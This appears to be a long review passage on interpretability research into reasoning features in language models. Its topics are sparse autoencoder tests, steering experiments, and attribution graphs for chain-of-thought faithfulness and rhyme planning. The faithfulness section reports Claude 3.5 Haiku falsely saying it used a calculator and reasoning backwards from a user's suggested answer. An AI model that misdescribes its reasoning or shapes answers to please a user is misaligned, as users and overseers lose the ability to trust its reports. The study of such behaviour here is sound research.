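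| Model and text used for the SAE | All 200 candidates | 46 accepted features |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 9% | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning model and text, text first | 78% | 60% |
| Reasoning model and text, model first | 73% | 51% |

The third row is the most informative, because the base model was given text with all the usual reasoning words and still had almost none of the accepted features. Training changed something about how the model represents this text. But as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge, a feature would also count as missing if its direction had only rotated.

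Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models reason, instead of matching directions. They trained very small SAEs, mostly with 5–15 features, on the average activation of each sentence in a reasoning model's output, and treated each feature as a category of reasoning. For each category, they trained a steering vector to make the base model's next token match the reasoning model's wherever the two differed.

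In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. When they disagree about the next token, the SAE picks a category and the base model receives that category's vector. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

The result depended on how the reasoning model was trained. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, recovery averaged 76% across three mathematics benchmarks. On one benchmark, the largest hybrid scored 95.5%, compared with 69.5% for the base model and 97.2% for the reasoning model. For distilled models, recovery averaged only about 8%, or 11% in the paper's figure, which includes a model with both kinds of training. Venhoff and colleagues conclude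 that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation gives it new ones.

One of their distilled models is the Llama model that Galichin and colleagues studied. Its recovery was close to zero or slightly negative on all three benchmarks, which is consistent with its reasoning features being nearly absent from the base model. Distillation may therefore have partly produced those features, and a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning could have more in common with its base model.

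Venhoff and colleagues also ran the most thorough random controls of these studies, on two of the reinforcement-learning models. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Recovery fell to 20–28% with a random category at each position, and was negative with random vectors of the same length. Steering at random positions gave −8% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one. The gains therefore depend on which directions the hybrid uses and when it uses them. However, the vectors were trained to predict the reasoning model's preferred words, and none of these controls boosts those words directly. The hybrid also gets its timing from a reasoning model that has read the same problem, so the hybrid's accuracy does not measure what the base model could do alone.

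## Testing reasoning features with inserted words and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues tested whether a candidate feature responds to reasoning or only to the words that usually come with it. They inserted those words into text that contained no reasoning, and had a language model rewrite passages of reasoning without them.

Their tests amount to three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on text that shares the vocabulary or sentence patterns of reasoning but contains no reasoning, and stay active when the same reasoning is reworded. Most candidate features from earlier studies had met only the first requirement, although some could also change the model's output.

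### How a sparse dictionary can lose reasoning

Ma and colleagues start with a mathematical argument for why the usual methods might find words instead of reasoning. In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ stands for everything about the reasoning that varies from passage to passage. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The dictionary is ideal, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions, all at right angles to each other.

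An L1 penalty of $\lambda$ per unit again lowers each feature's value by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if its direction is weaker than that. The cue has all its strength in one direction, so it loses only $\lambda/2$. The variation has to share its strength among $k-1$ directions, which leaves about $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ for each. As $k$ grows, more of these fall below the cut-off. Ma and colleagues prove that the squared values of all the features for the variation add up, on average, to at most

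$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $u$ is the cut-off divided by the typical strength in one direction.

Suppose $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, so the cut-off is 0.1. The cue keeps 0.9 of its size, or 81% in the squared units of the bound. If the variation covers 100 directions, the typical strength in each is also 0.1, $u$ is 1, and the dictionary recovers at most 48% of the variation. If it covers 900 directions, $u$ is 3 and the bound is 0.3%. The bound is loose, and an exact expression in the proof gives about 15% and 0.04% of the variation recovered.

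A dictionary that keeps only the $K$ largest values has a similar problem. The share of the variation that it recovers is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

which is 19% for ten features and 900 directions. This loss is separate from absorption, since it comes only from how thinly the variation spreads.

The argument depends heavily on each piece of reasoning being spread thinly across the 900 directions. If each piece instead used just one of those directions at full strength, the feature for that direction would keep 0.9 of its size, as the cue does. SAEs are designed on the assumption that activations are sums of a few strong directions, and the theorem covers a case where this assumption fails. In that case a dictionary could keep the cue and lose the reasoning, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in a real model.

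### Inserting words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking method. The six models had 2 to 12 billion parameters. One was the distilled Llama model that Galichin and colleagues had studied, with the same dictionary. The reasoning text came either from s1K or from General Inquiry, a set of about 6,000 questions on subjects such as science, logic puzzles and everyday decisions. For each configuration, they usually selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from web text.

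For each feature, they listed the single tokens, pairs and triples on which it was most active. They then inserted some of these into 500 web passages of up to 64 tokens. There were eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or inserting one triple. To measure the effect, they compared the feature's activation with its activation on 500 unmodified passages:

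$$d = \frac{\text{mean with insertion} - \text{mean without}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

The researchers measured the effect with Cohen's $d$ and kept the result for whichever of the eight methods worked best. They called a feature "token-driven" if $d$ was at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "weakly token-driven" from 0.2 to 0.5. Features below 0.2, or with no statistically significant effect, were "context-dependent".

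These classes cover very different effect sizes. If activations followed a normal distribution, a random passage with inserted words would activate the feature more than a random unmodified passage 71% of the time at a $d$ of 0.8, and 56% of the time at a $d$ of 0.2. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The table shows the percentage of candidates with a large effect (0.8 or more) and with any effect (0.2 or more) in the 14 main configurations.

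| Model and layer | s1K, large | s1K, any | General Inquiry, large | General Inquiry, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 54% | 79% | 47% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23% | 45% | 33% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | 38% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 58% | 90% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63% | 90% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66% | 89% | 39% | 72% |
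| Distilled Llama 8B, layer 19 | 46% | 77% | 25% | 59% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 45–90% and describes these features as "activating" after the insertion, but the range includes every feature with at least a small effect. Only 23–66% of candidates, 44% on average, showed a large effect. With 500 passages in each group, a $d$ of 0.2 is unlikely to be due to chance, but a feature whose activation rises so little can hardly be called a word detector.

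With the other eight configurations included, the share of candidates showing any effect ranges from 43% to 96%. The highest shares come from Gemma-3-4B, under two other ways of ranking the candidates. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1–8% of candidates showed a large effect. Sensitivity to inserted words therefore varies a lot between models or their dictionaries.

Ma and colleagues also give the activation levels for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. Averaged over the candidate features, the mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144. Inserting a few words thus raised the mean almost to its level on reasoning text, but a typical candidate was still well short of its usual level there. The most active features and passages probably account for much of the rise in the mean.

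The comparison passages also contained no inserted words. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B with s1K, putting the words at the start worked best for about 70% of features. Inserting unrelated words there would have shown how much of the rise came from disrupting the passage. Even a feature for reasoning might rise a little when "First, I need to" appears, because a model can only detect reasoning from the words in a text, and that phrase is good evidence that reasoning will follow.

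Another comparison supports Ma and colleagues' conclusion without inserting any words. For each Gemma 3 model and layer, they compared the 100 best candidate features from s1K with the 100 best from General Inquiry. Each pair of lists shared only 11–32 features. Mathematics may need some kinds of reasoning that general questions do not, but features for reasoning in general should appear on both lists. Most of the candidates evidently depend on something more specific to one dataset, such as its subject or style.

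### A repeat of the test and a measure of context

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) repeated the insertion test on the distilled Llama model in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* and got similar results. Of 100 candidate features, they classed 46 as token-driven, 12 as partially token-driven, 21 as weakly token-driven and 21 as context-dependent. Ma and colleagues had found 46, 12, 19 and 23, respectively.

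Lin and colleagues also measured how much context each feature uses. For a feature with activation $z$ at some token, they calculated how sensitive $z$ is to a small change in the starting vector $x_t$ of that token and each token before it. They turned these sensitivities into shares and took the entropy:

$$p_t = \frac{\lVert \partial z / \partial x_t \rVert^2}{\sum_s \lVert \partial z / \partial x_s \rVert^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

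A feature's nonlocality, $H$, is 0 bits if a single token determines its activation and 7 bits if 128 tokens matter equally. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored about 1 bit, and a feature for expressions of uncertainty scored about 5 bits. Nonlocality differs from token entropy, which concerns only the tokens on which a feature is active.

In the distilled Llama model, a randomly chosen context-dependent candidate has higher nonlocality than a randomly chosen token-driven one 73–84% of the time, depending on the layer. The inserted-word test therefore agrees fairly well with nonlocality, even though nonlocality uses only gradients on natural text.

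The two groups' average entropies are closer than this agreement suggests. At layer 19, token-driven candidates averaged 4.38 bits and context-dependent ones 4.68, equivalent to about 21 and 26 equally important tokens. Even the token-driven features seem to draw on a fair amount of context, though a few words are enough to raise their activation. Many of them may respond to a style or type of sentence rather than to single words or to reasoning.

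Both groups chose their candidates by contrast rather than by ReasonScore, so neither tested the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had accepted. Lin and colleagues compared ReasonScore with nonlocality for 98 features and found a weak negative correlation of −0.21, so a high ReasonScore does not indicate that a feature uses a wide context.

### Searching for counterexamples

Context-dependent features had passed the insertion test, but they could still respond to a pattern that three inserted words do not reproduce. Ma and colleagues looked for such patterns with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, in up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration. The procedure had four steps:

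1. Gemini received the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating reasoning passages, and proposed what the feature detects.
2. It wrote five texts that fit this description but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning passages.
3. The researchers ran these through the model that contained the feature. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it raised the feature above half of its highest activation on reasoning. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.
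4. Gemini revised its attempts for up to ten rounds, or until it had three of each kind, and then classified the feature.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features it examined in the 14 main configurations as genuine. It classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. The result was the same for 126 features from the other configurations.

The appendix lists examples from layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B. One feature was active on "I" in solutions to simple word problems that began with "First, I need to". It was just as active on "First, I need to wipe the table." When Gemini rewrote one of the solutions to begin "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", the feature barely activated. The arithmetic was the same, so the feature responds to the phrase.

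Other counterexamples are less natural. To activate a feature for careful, step-by-step language, Gemini wrote "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply," which is packed with words that activate the feature. This proves that the feature can activate without reasoning, but few people write like this, so the example is weak evidence of how often that happens on ordinary text.

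Some of the texts that supposedly lack reasoning contain simple practical reasoning. In one, someone assembling a bookshelf writes "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece", then plans to look for the pre-drilled holes. A feature active on this text may track a kind of planning that didn't count as reasoning under Gemini's instructions.

The paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they can remove the reasoning itself. One of the original passages works through where ethical problems might arise in AI development. Its paraphrase begins "Ethical risks in AI development are most prominent in the data collection phase". This states a conclusion without the steps that led to it, so a true reasoning feature might well be inactive. Many of the other paraphrases, such as the marble problem, keep the steps but often drop the first person and the announcements of what comes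 next. Ma and colleagues treat these as surface style, but in a model that reasons by writing, announcing the next step may be part of the reasoning.

The result of zero out of 248 is also partly due to the design. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes, and it both wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdict. Ma and colleagues don't report testing the procedure on a feature that most researchers accept as abstract, such as the antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so we don't know how often it would reject a good feature. The search does show convincingly that none of the 248 features is a clean detector of reasoning. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out features that respond partly to reasoning and partly to its usual phrasing.

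Measuring typical behaviour would be fairer than looking for the worst case. Lin and colleagues did this for 96 of the candidates in the distilled Llama model, using both paraphrases and shuffled text. For each kind of altered text, they measured how much of the feature's activation survived:

$$R = \frac{z_{\text{altered}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

The paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning in different words, while shuffling the original words destroys it. A feature's score is its median $R$ on paraphrases minus its median $R$ on shuffled text. If a feature keeps 60% of its activation under paraphrase and 80% under shuffling, its score is −0.2, and it probably responds to the words rather than the meaning.

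The typical score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent class. It also rose weakly with nonlocality (correlation 0.27). So features that are less affected by inserted words tend to track meaning better. This is compatible with the results from Gemini, because a feature can keep much of its activity under most paraphrases and still become inactive under a few. "Context-dependent" is therefore a useful distinction, and the candidates are not all equally superficial.

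### Steering with and without reasoning features

Ma and colleagues also steered three of their highest-ranked features in Gemma-3-12B by adding twice each feature's maximum activation. Two of the features caused large drops in benchmark scores, although they describe the effect as "minimal changes" in their abstract. Without steering, the model solved 26.7% of AIME 2024 problems and 37.9% of GPQA Diamond questions. One feature lowered these scores to 20.0% and 13.6%, and another to 10.0% and 20.2%. The third left the AIME score unchanged and lowered the GPQA score to 33.3%.

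Random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score of 13.6% suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. Steering this strong can disrupt a model whatever the feature represents, and the experiment had no random directions for comparison, so it can't show whether these features matter for reasoning. The result is evidence that amplifying a reasoning feature doesn't reliably help, but the features may still have an influence.

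Galichin and colleagues, by contrast, highlight a 2.2% gain from amplifying features with the same formula and strength in the distilled Llama model. Lin and colleagues later compared several kinds of steering in that model, including slightly strengthening every feature in random groups that each contained a fifth of the dictionary. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500.

| Steering | Accuracy |
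|---|---|
| None | 86.5% |
| Fifth of features with the highest nonlocality | 91.1% |
| Fifth with the lowest nonlocality | 90.3% |
| Random fifth | 90.1% |
| One feature chosen by ReasonScore | 90.4% |

Changing random features produced most of the gain. This is an imperfect control for the ReasonScore feature, because it makes small changes to thousands of features instead of a large change to one. A single random feature changed by the same amount would be a better control. Even so, a gain of a few points on this benchmark is now weak evidence that a feature represents reasoning.

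The gains also did not carry over to Gemma 2 9B or Qwen3-8B. Lin and colleagues point out that the unsteered distilled models sometimes degenerate while generating text, but the other two models do not. Many kinds of steering may therefore help the distilled models simply by preventing this.

Lin and colleagues found a clearer example of features that evidently improve a behaviour without detecting what it is about. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Another group had picked 25 features that made the same Llama model better at resisting jailbreaks, but 21 of them were active almost only on the first token of an undisguised request, whatever its content. Steering with those 21 raised the rate of successful defence from 51.1% to 91.1%. Steering with the four that did respond to content left the rate at 50.4%, and steering with a random direction of the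 same length as the 21-feature push raised it to 63.0%.

### Reasoning spread over longer text

Ma and colleagues cut all their texts to 64 tokens, which is shorter than most reasoning. In an appendix, they describe the chains of thought as truncated, which would mean they kept mostly the openings. That would help explain why so many of the patterns they found are opening phrases such as "Let's break down" and "We are given". Backtracking and checking usually come later, so the study provides less evidence about features for them.

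The features may also cover too little text, since a change of plan can take several sentences. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary, token-level SAEs with ones trained on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. All the SAEs were trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base with the same billion tokens of text, and each had 65,536 features.

Wang and colleagues had a language model write 500 passages for each of five relations: cause and effect, planning, backtracking, reasoning from an assumption, and extending a pattern. For each SAE, they used 400 of each relation's passages to choose one feature for that relation. They set the feature's detection threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary documents would exceed it. They then tested the feature on the remaining 100 passages and two new versions of each. The cue-free version kept the relation but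 removed its typical words. For backtracking, this could be "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which doesn't use "wait". The cue-only version kept words of that kind but removed the relation, in a sentence such as "Please wait by the entrance".

The chunk-trained feature for backtracking detected 66% of the cue-free passages. The features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%, no better than the false-positive rate their thresholds allow on unrelated text. One of these SAEs had been trained to keep its features steady across neighbouring tokens. It was the best of all at recognising the original passages, but that success evidently depended on their wording.

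The results look more modest on a summary score that averages the share of cue-free passages a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages it correctly ignores. A feature that is never active would score 50%. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, while three versions of an SAE that reconstructs a chunk and also predicts its neighbour scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. Even these higher-scoring features are far from reliable detectors of reasoning.

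The test also favours the chunk-trained SAEs. Wang and colleagues took the words for the cue-only passages from those that activated the token-level features, and removed such words from the cue-free passages, but did not do the same for words that might activate the chunk-trained features. They defend this choice as realistic because someone searching for examples of reasoning would want to find those without obvious cue words. The test is a good way to check whether the token-level features depend on the words that activate them, but a weaker way to check whether the chunk-trained features depend on particular words.

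In both this study and that of Ma and colleagues, the model reads reasoning it did not write. A feature that detects a change of plan in a story may not be active when the model changes its own approach to a problem, and a feature that helps the model solve problems might be inactive while it reads someone else's solution. The tests can therefore show that a feature doesn't detect reasoning in text, but they can't show which features the model uses when it reasons.

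Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that many features represent reasoning together. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) provides some evidence on this, using probes that predict properties of a whole reasoning step. Features from a token-level SAE predicted most of these properties about as badly as simple statistical baselines, even when a small transformer combined the features from every token in the step. Features from an SAE trained on whole steps did better, and predicted whether a step was correct or logical with accuracy at least 10% above that of always choosing the more common answer.

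If the token-level features had jointly contained this information, the combined version should have had a good chance of finding it. Its failure makes it less likely that this SAE's token-level features contain the information, though the probe could also have missed it. The success of the step-level features shows only that the information is available, since correct and incorrect steps may differ in length, notation or confidence of wording, and a probe can use any of these.

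## Comparing written reasoning with the features behind the answer

When a model writes that the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, it may have worked out the root, guessed it, or picked 0.8 because that leads to an answer someone has already suggested. The sentence reads the same in all three cases. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the steps it describes are the ones that produced the answer. Examining the model's features is one way to check faithfulness while the model generates its own reasoning, rather than while it reads someone else's.

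Earlier tests looked only at behaviour. *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* (2023) describes experiments that cut a chain short or add mistakes to it, then check whether the final answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably didn't determine it. Models relied on their chains much more for some tasks than for others. But these tests can miss a step that the model made up to fit a known answer and then used. Suppose a model expects the answer 4, so it writes 0.8 as an intermediate value and multiplies it by 5. Changing the 0.8 to 0.6 may well change the answer to 3, so the chain would pass even though the model got the 0.8 by working backwards from the answer it expected.

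### Three arithmetic prompts

Lindsey and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku and used attribution graphs to compare it with two other arithmetic prompts.

In the faithful example, the model needs the square root of 0.64. Its graph contains features for the square root of 64, and these lead to the 8 in 0.8. The model ignores the decimal point at first, but the written step and the internal one are essentially the same calculation.

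The next prompt required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. The model gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth.

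This is the least certain of the three results, because it rests on something missing from a graph that captures only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model could be making an informed guess, since the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be near 1 or −1. The absolute value of the cosine is at least 0.9 for about 29% of random angles and below 0.1 for only about 6%. Even so, such a guess would not be the calculation the model described. A reader can also tell from the text alone that the description was false, because there was no calculator.

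The third prompt needs the same cosine, multiplied by 5, but here the user says that they worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model gives the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4. (Taking 23,423 as radians, the cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.8.) The written steps and the path in the graph run in opposite directions:

$$\text{written:}\quad \cos(23423) = 0.8 \;\rightarrow\; 5 \times 0.8 = 4$$

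$$\text{internal:}\quad 4 \;\rightarrow\; 4 \div 5 = 0.8 \;\rightarrow\; \text{“}\cos(23423) = 0.8\text{”}$$

The "4" features come from the user's hint, and the "5" features come from the 5 in the problem and the model's own phrase about multiplying by 5. Together with "divide by 5" features, the "4" and "5" features activate features for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which activate features that promote the token "8". Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. The term refers to how the model reaches the answer and doesn't imply that the model has a motive.

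### Testing the backward path

To check the path, the researchers inhibited each group of features in it, which weakened the later groups as the graph predicted. Inhibiting "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made the model less likely to begin the value with an 8, and inhibiting "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8. The features therefore contributed to the number the model wrote. Inhibition is an imprecise test, though, since suppressing the "5" features might disrupt any calculation with a 5 in it.

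When Lindsey and colleagues changed the hint in the cosine prompt, the model produced a chain of thought that ended at whatever answer the user suggested. With a hint of 3, for example, it would have to give a cosine of about 0.6. When they varied the suggested answer in the square-root prompt, the model did some second-guessing but still computed the square root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer. They report inhibition experiments only for the hinted cosine, so the evidence that the square-root reasoning is faithful consists of its graph and this comparison.

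A researcher can show that the model relied on the hint by changing it and checking whether the answer changes, without looking inside the model. The features also show how the hint entered the calculation. They could be more useful when a researcher doesn't know which part of a prompt to vary, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this; they already had a clear guess about what they would find. They also couldn't explain why the model attended to the hint, because a graph with frozen attention doesn't show this. They suspect that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were involved.

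### An explanation written after the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku also misdescribes how it adds 36 and 59. The researchers asked for the sum in one word, received "95", and then asked how the model got it. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the answer "95" in this longer conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone, where one path estimates the total and another finds the last digit.

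The description is partly right. The model does combine the 6 with the 9, through the "_6 + _9" feature, to get the final 5. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1. The tens digit comes instead from the estimate of about 92, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which would describe the method taught at school. It learned to add through whatever internal changes made its predictions more accurate, and nothing in that process required its method to match its explanation.

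The example is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the explanation came after the answer and can't have helped to produce it. If the model had written out the column method first, it might have used each written digit to get the next. Its account of the overall procedure could then be accurate, even if it still computed "6 + 9" in a way it couldn't describe.

### From short prompts to long chains

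The researchers chose these few examples, all from one older model, because the method worked on them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Reasoning models write far longer chains. A long chain may also mix all three patterns, with a real calculation in one sentence and a guess in the next, so one faithful step would be little evidence that the others are faithful.

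The cosine prompts can't show how often Haiku reasons backwards either, since the researchers designed one of them around a suggested answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for after-the-fact rationalisation on more ordinary questions and found a rate of 7% for the same model. That figure is based on the model's answers, not its features, so we can't tell from it whether the model used anything like the "divide by 5" path in those cases.

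Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking for internal signs of unfaithful reasoning that hold across many prompts, which could make automatic detection possible. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* tries this with probes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using multiple-choice exam questions that come with a hint. Probes applied at the end of the chain of thought consistently predicted which option the hint had named. However, the hint is in the prompt, so the model's activations could contain that option even if the hint didn't influence the answer.

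As of late 2026, models are also getting better at reasoning without written steps. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this improvement to base models that predict text more accurately and to some changes in architecture.

### Swapping features between prompts in Pythia

Chen and colleagues tested two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each problem appeared in two prompts. The plain prompt contained only the problem, while the "chain-of-thought" prompt put three other problems with worked solutions before it. They tested up to 1,000 problems per condition instead of studying a few in detail.

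For each prompt, they took the residual stream at layer 2, at the final token, and encoded it with an SAE. They then replaced a set $S$ of feature values in the plain run with the values from the chain-of-thought run:

$$h^{\text{patched}}_i = \begin{cases} h^{\text{CoT}}_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ h^{\text{plain}}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They decoded the result into an activation, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

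The set $S$ contained the $K$ features whose values differed most between the two runs. The experiment also included the reverse swap, which put features from the plain run into the chain-of-thought run. The table gives approximate results for dictionaries four and eight times as wide as the activation.

| Model | Dictionary | Chain-of-thought features into plain run | Plain features into chain-of-thought run |
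|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 4× | +2.5 with two features, falling to +1.8 with more | little change |
| 2.8B | 8× | +3.2 with two features, settling at +2.4 | gradual loss |
| 70M | 4× | falls to −8 | falls slightly less steeply |
| 70M | 8× | below zero throughout, lowest about −3 | +3 with two features, settling at +1 |

With natural logarithms, an increase of 2.5 makes the answer about 12 times as probable, and a drop of 8 makes it about 3,000 times less probable. In the small model, the change for a single problem could be as large as 30 in either direction.

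The 2025 preprint by Chen and colleagues calls the difference between the models a "scale threshold", but the 2026 conference version describes it only as a contrast between two sizes. The more cautious wording is right, because two models aren't enough to locate a threshold. Some of the difference could also come from layer 2's relative depth instead of model size, since layer 2 is a third of the way through the six-layer small model but only a sixteenth of the way through the 32-layer large one.

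### What the random features reveal

As a control, Chen and colleagues also swapped randomly chosen features. In the larger model, these often did better than the features that differed most between the runs. In one example, they report that the model's "confidence" improved from 1.2 to 4.3. Log-probabilities can't be positive, so these figures are presumably the increases in log-probability from swapping the top-ranked and the random features, respectively. They interpret the result to mean that useful information from the worked examples is spread over many moderately active features.

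That depends on how they drew the random features, which the paper describes in two ways. According to the methods section, they sampled from the whole dictionary, which would have 10,240 features at the smaller width. If 100 of those were active in either run, a random set of 20 would contain an active one only about a fifth of the time. Most swaps would change nothing, so the gain would have to come from somewhere else. It could come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which replaces the model's own activation in every patched run. Passing the plain activation through the SAE without swapping any features would show how much this matters, but the paper reports no such test.

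The results section instead describes the random features as ones that the chain-of-thought prompt activated. If so, the interpretation is more plausible, but the control doesn't show what unrelated features would do. Either way, the experiment doesn't identify a small set of features responsible for the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt and don't specify which one encoded the two runs in the swap. If each run had its own SAE, the swap would be meaningless, because the two sets of features would not correspond. The features also lack reliable labels. The researchers had a language model describe 50 features per condition and predict their activity from the descriptions. In the larger model, the average correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.056 for chain-of-thought features and −0.013 for plain ones. The difference is statistically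 significant, but both correlations are close to zero, so the descriptions were almost useless for predicting the features' activity.

### Better odds for an answer the model still gets wrong

The swap transfers the effect of having read three worked examples. The activations come from the end of the prompt, before the models write any reasoning of their own, and the worked examples are solutions to other problems. Even a cleaner version of this experiment therefore could not show that a written chain of thought produced an answer.

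Those examples also show what kind of text comes next. After a bare word problem, a model might continue with another sentence, a new question or a line break. After three solved problems, a solution with numbers in it is much more likely. A feature for "a number comes next" would raise the probability of the correct number along with many wrong ones. The execution features in Gemma similarly often specify a kind of word. Chen and colleagues measured only the correct answer, so they can't separate this effect from progress on the problem. Comparing the correct number with plausible wrong ones would separate the two.

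Models like these rarely solve GSM8K problems, and Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy with or without the swap. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, making it 12 times as likely raises it to about 0.12%, and the model will still almost always be wrong. The model may not be doing any successful multi-step calculation that the features could reveal, and layer 2 of 32 would be an early place to look for one.

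In a more direct test, a researcher would let a model that usually solves the problems write out its solution, then change the features for one intermediate result without changing the text. If the written result were still 12 but the model continued as though the value were 15, its next step would depend more on the internal value than on the written one.

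## A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets are a convenient place to look for steps that a model takes without writing them down. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line and fit the words before it, but the model writes those words first. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The model, choosing the most probable token at each step, wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

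### Planning and improvisation

Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to write such a line by improvising, choosing the rhyme only when it had to write it. Each word up to "starving" would be a likely continuation of the text so far. At the end, features for the right sound and features for the right meaning would together favour "rabbit".

If the model plans, it represents a possible last word before it starts the line, and this representation influences what it writes. The finished couplet can't show whether the model planned or improvised, since it could also reach "rabbit" by improvising well.

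The two accounts can be tested by changing a feature for "rabbit" at the line break. If the model improvises, the change should make no particular difference to the rhyme. If it plans, the change should alter the last word, and the words leading up to it should change to suit the new ending. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls these two effects forward and backward planning and proposes a way to measure each. Finding a "rabbit" feature active at the line break would not be enough to show planning, because the word "carrot" could activate it by association.

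### From the line break to the last word

Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph backwards from the word "rabbit" and found important parts of it at the line break. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, led to features for rhyming with sounds like "it" and "eet". The rhyming features activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features contributed to features at the end of the second line that promote the token "rabbit". The full graph also contained features for words with an "ab" sound, which matches the "ab" in "grab".

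The rhyme explains why the "habit" features were active better than association with the first line's subject does, because carrots have no obvious connection with habits.

At the line break, the researchers then suppressed the features for the candidate words and the rhyme, and injected features for other words and rhymes. This strongly affected the probabilities for the last word, as expected if the model plans ahead. The graph alone would have been weaker evidence, because it describes a stand-in model with frozen attention rather than the model itself.

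### The words before the rhyme

To check whether the model uses the planned last word when writing the rest of the line, Lindsey and colleagues computed another graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features appeared in it and promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which would give the model a natural way to mention a rabbit in a line about hunger.

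When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. They also had it rewrite the whole second line under each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment. The model changed the structure of the line as well as its ending, so that the new last word fitted.

The line-break features' effect on "like" is the strongest evidence against pure improvisation, because it shows that they influence the wording before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. If they affected only the last word, they might just be stored information about possible rhymes that the model uses at the end of the line. The model need not work out the entire line in advance, though. A feature for "rabbit" would be enough to produce this effect if it made a comparison more likely and later made "rabbit" more likely.

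### Steering one token at a time

In the best-known experiment, Lindsey and colleagues tested where the intervention has to happen. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected "green" at one token, measured the probability of a different last word, then repeated this for other tokens. Only steering at the line break had an effect.

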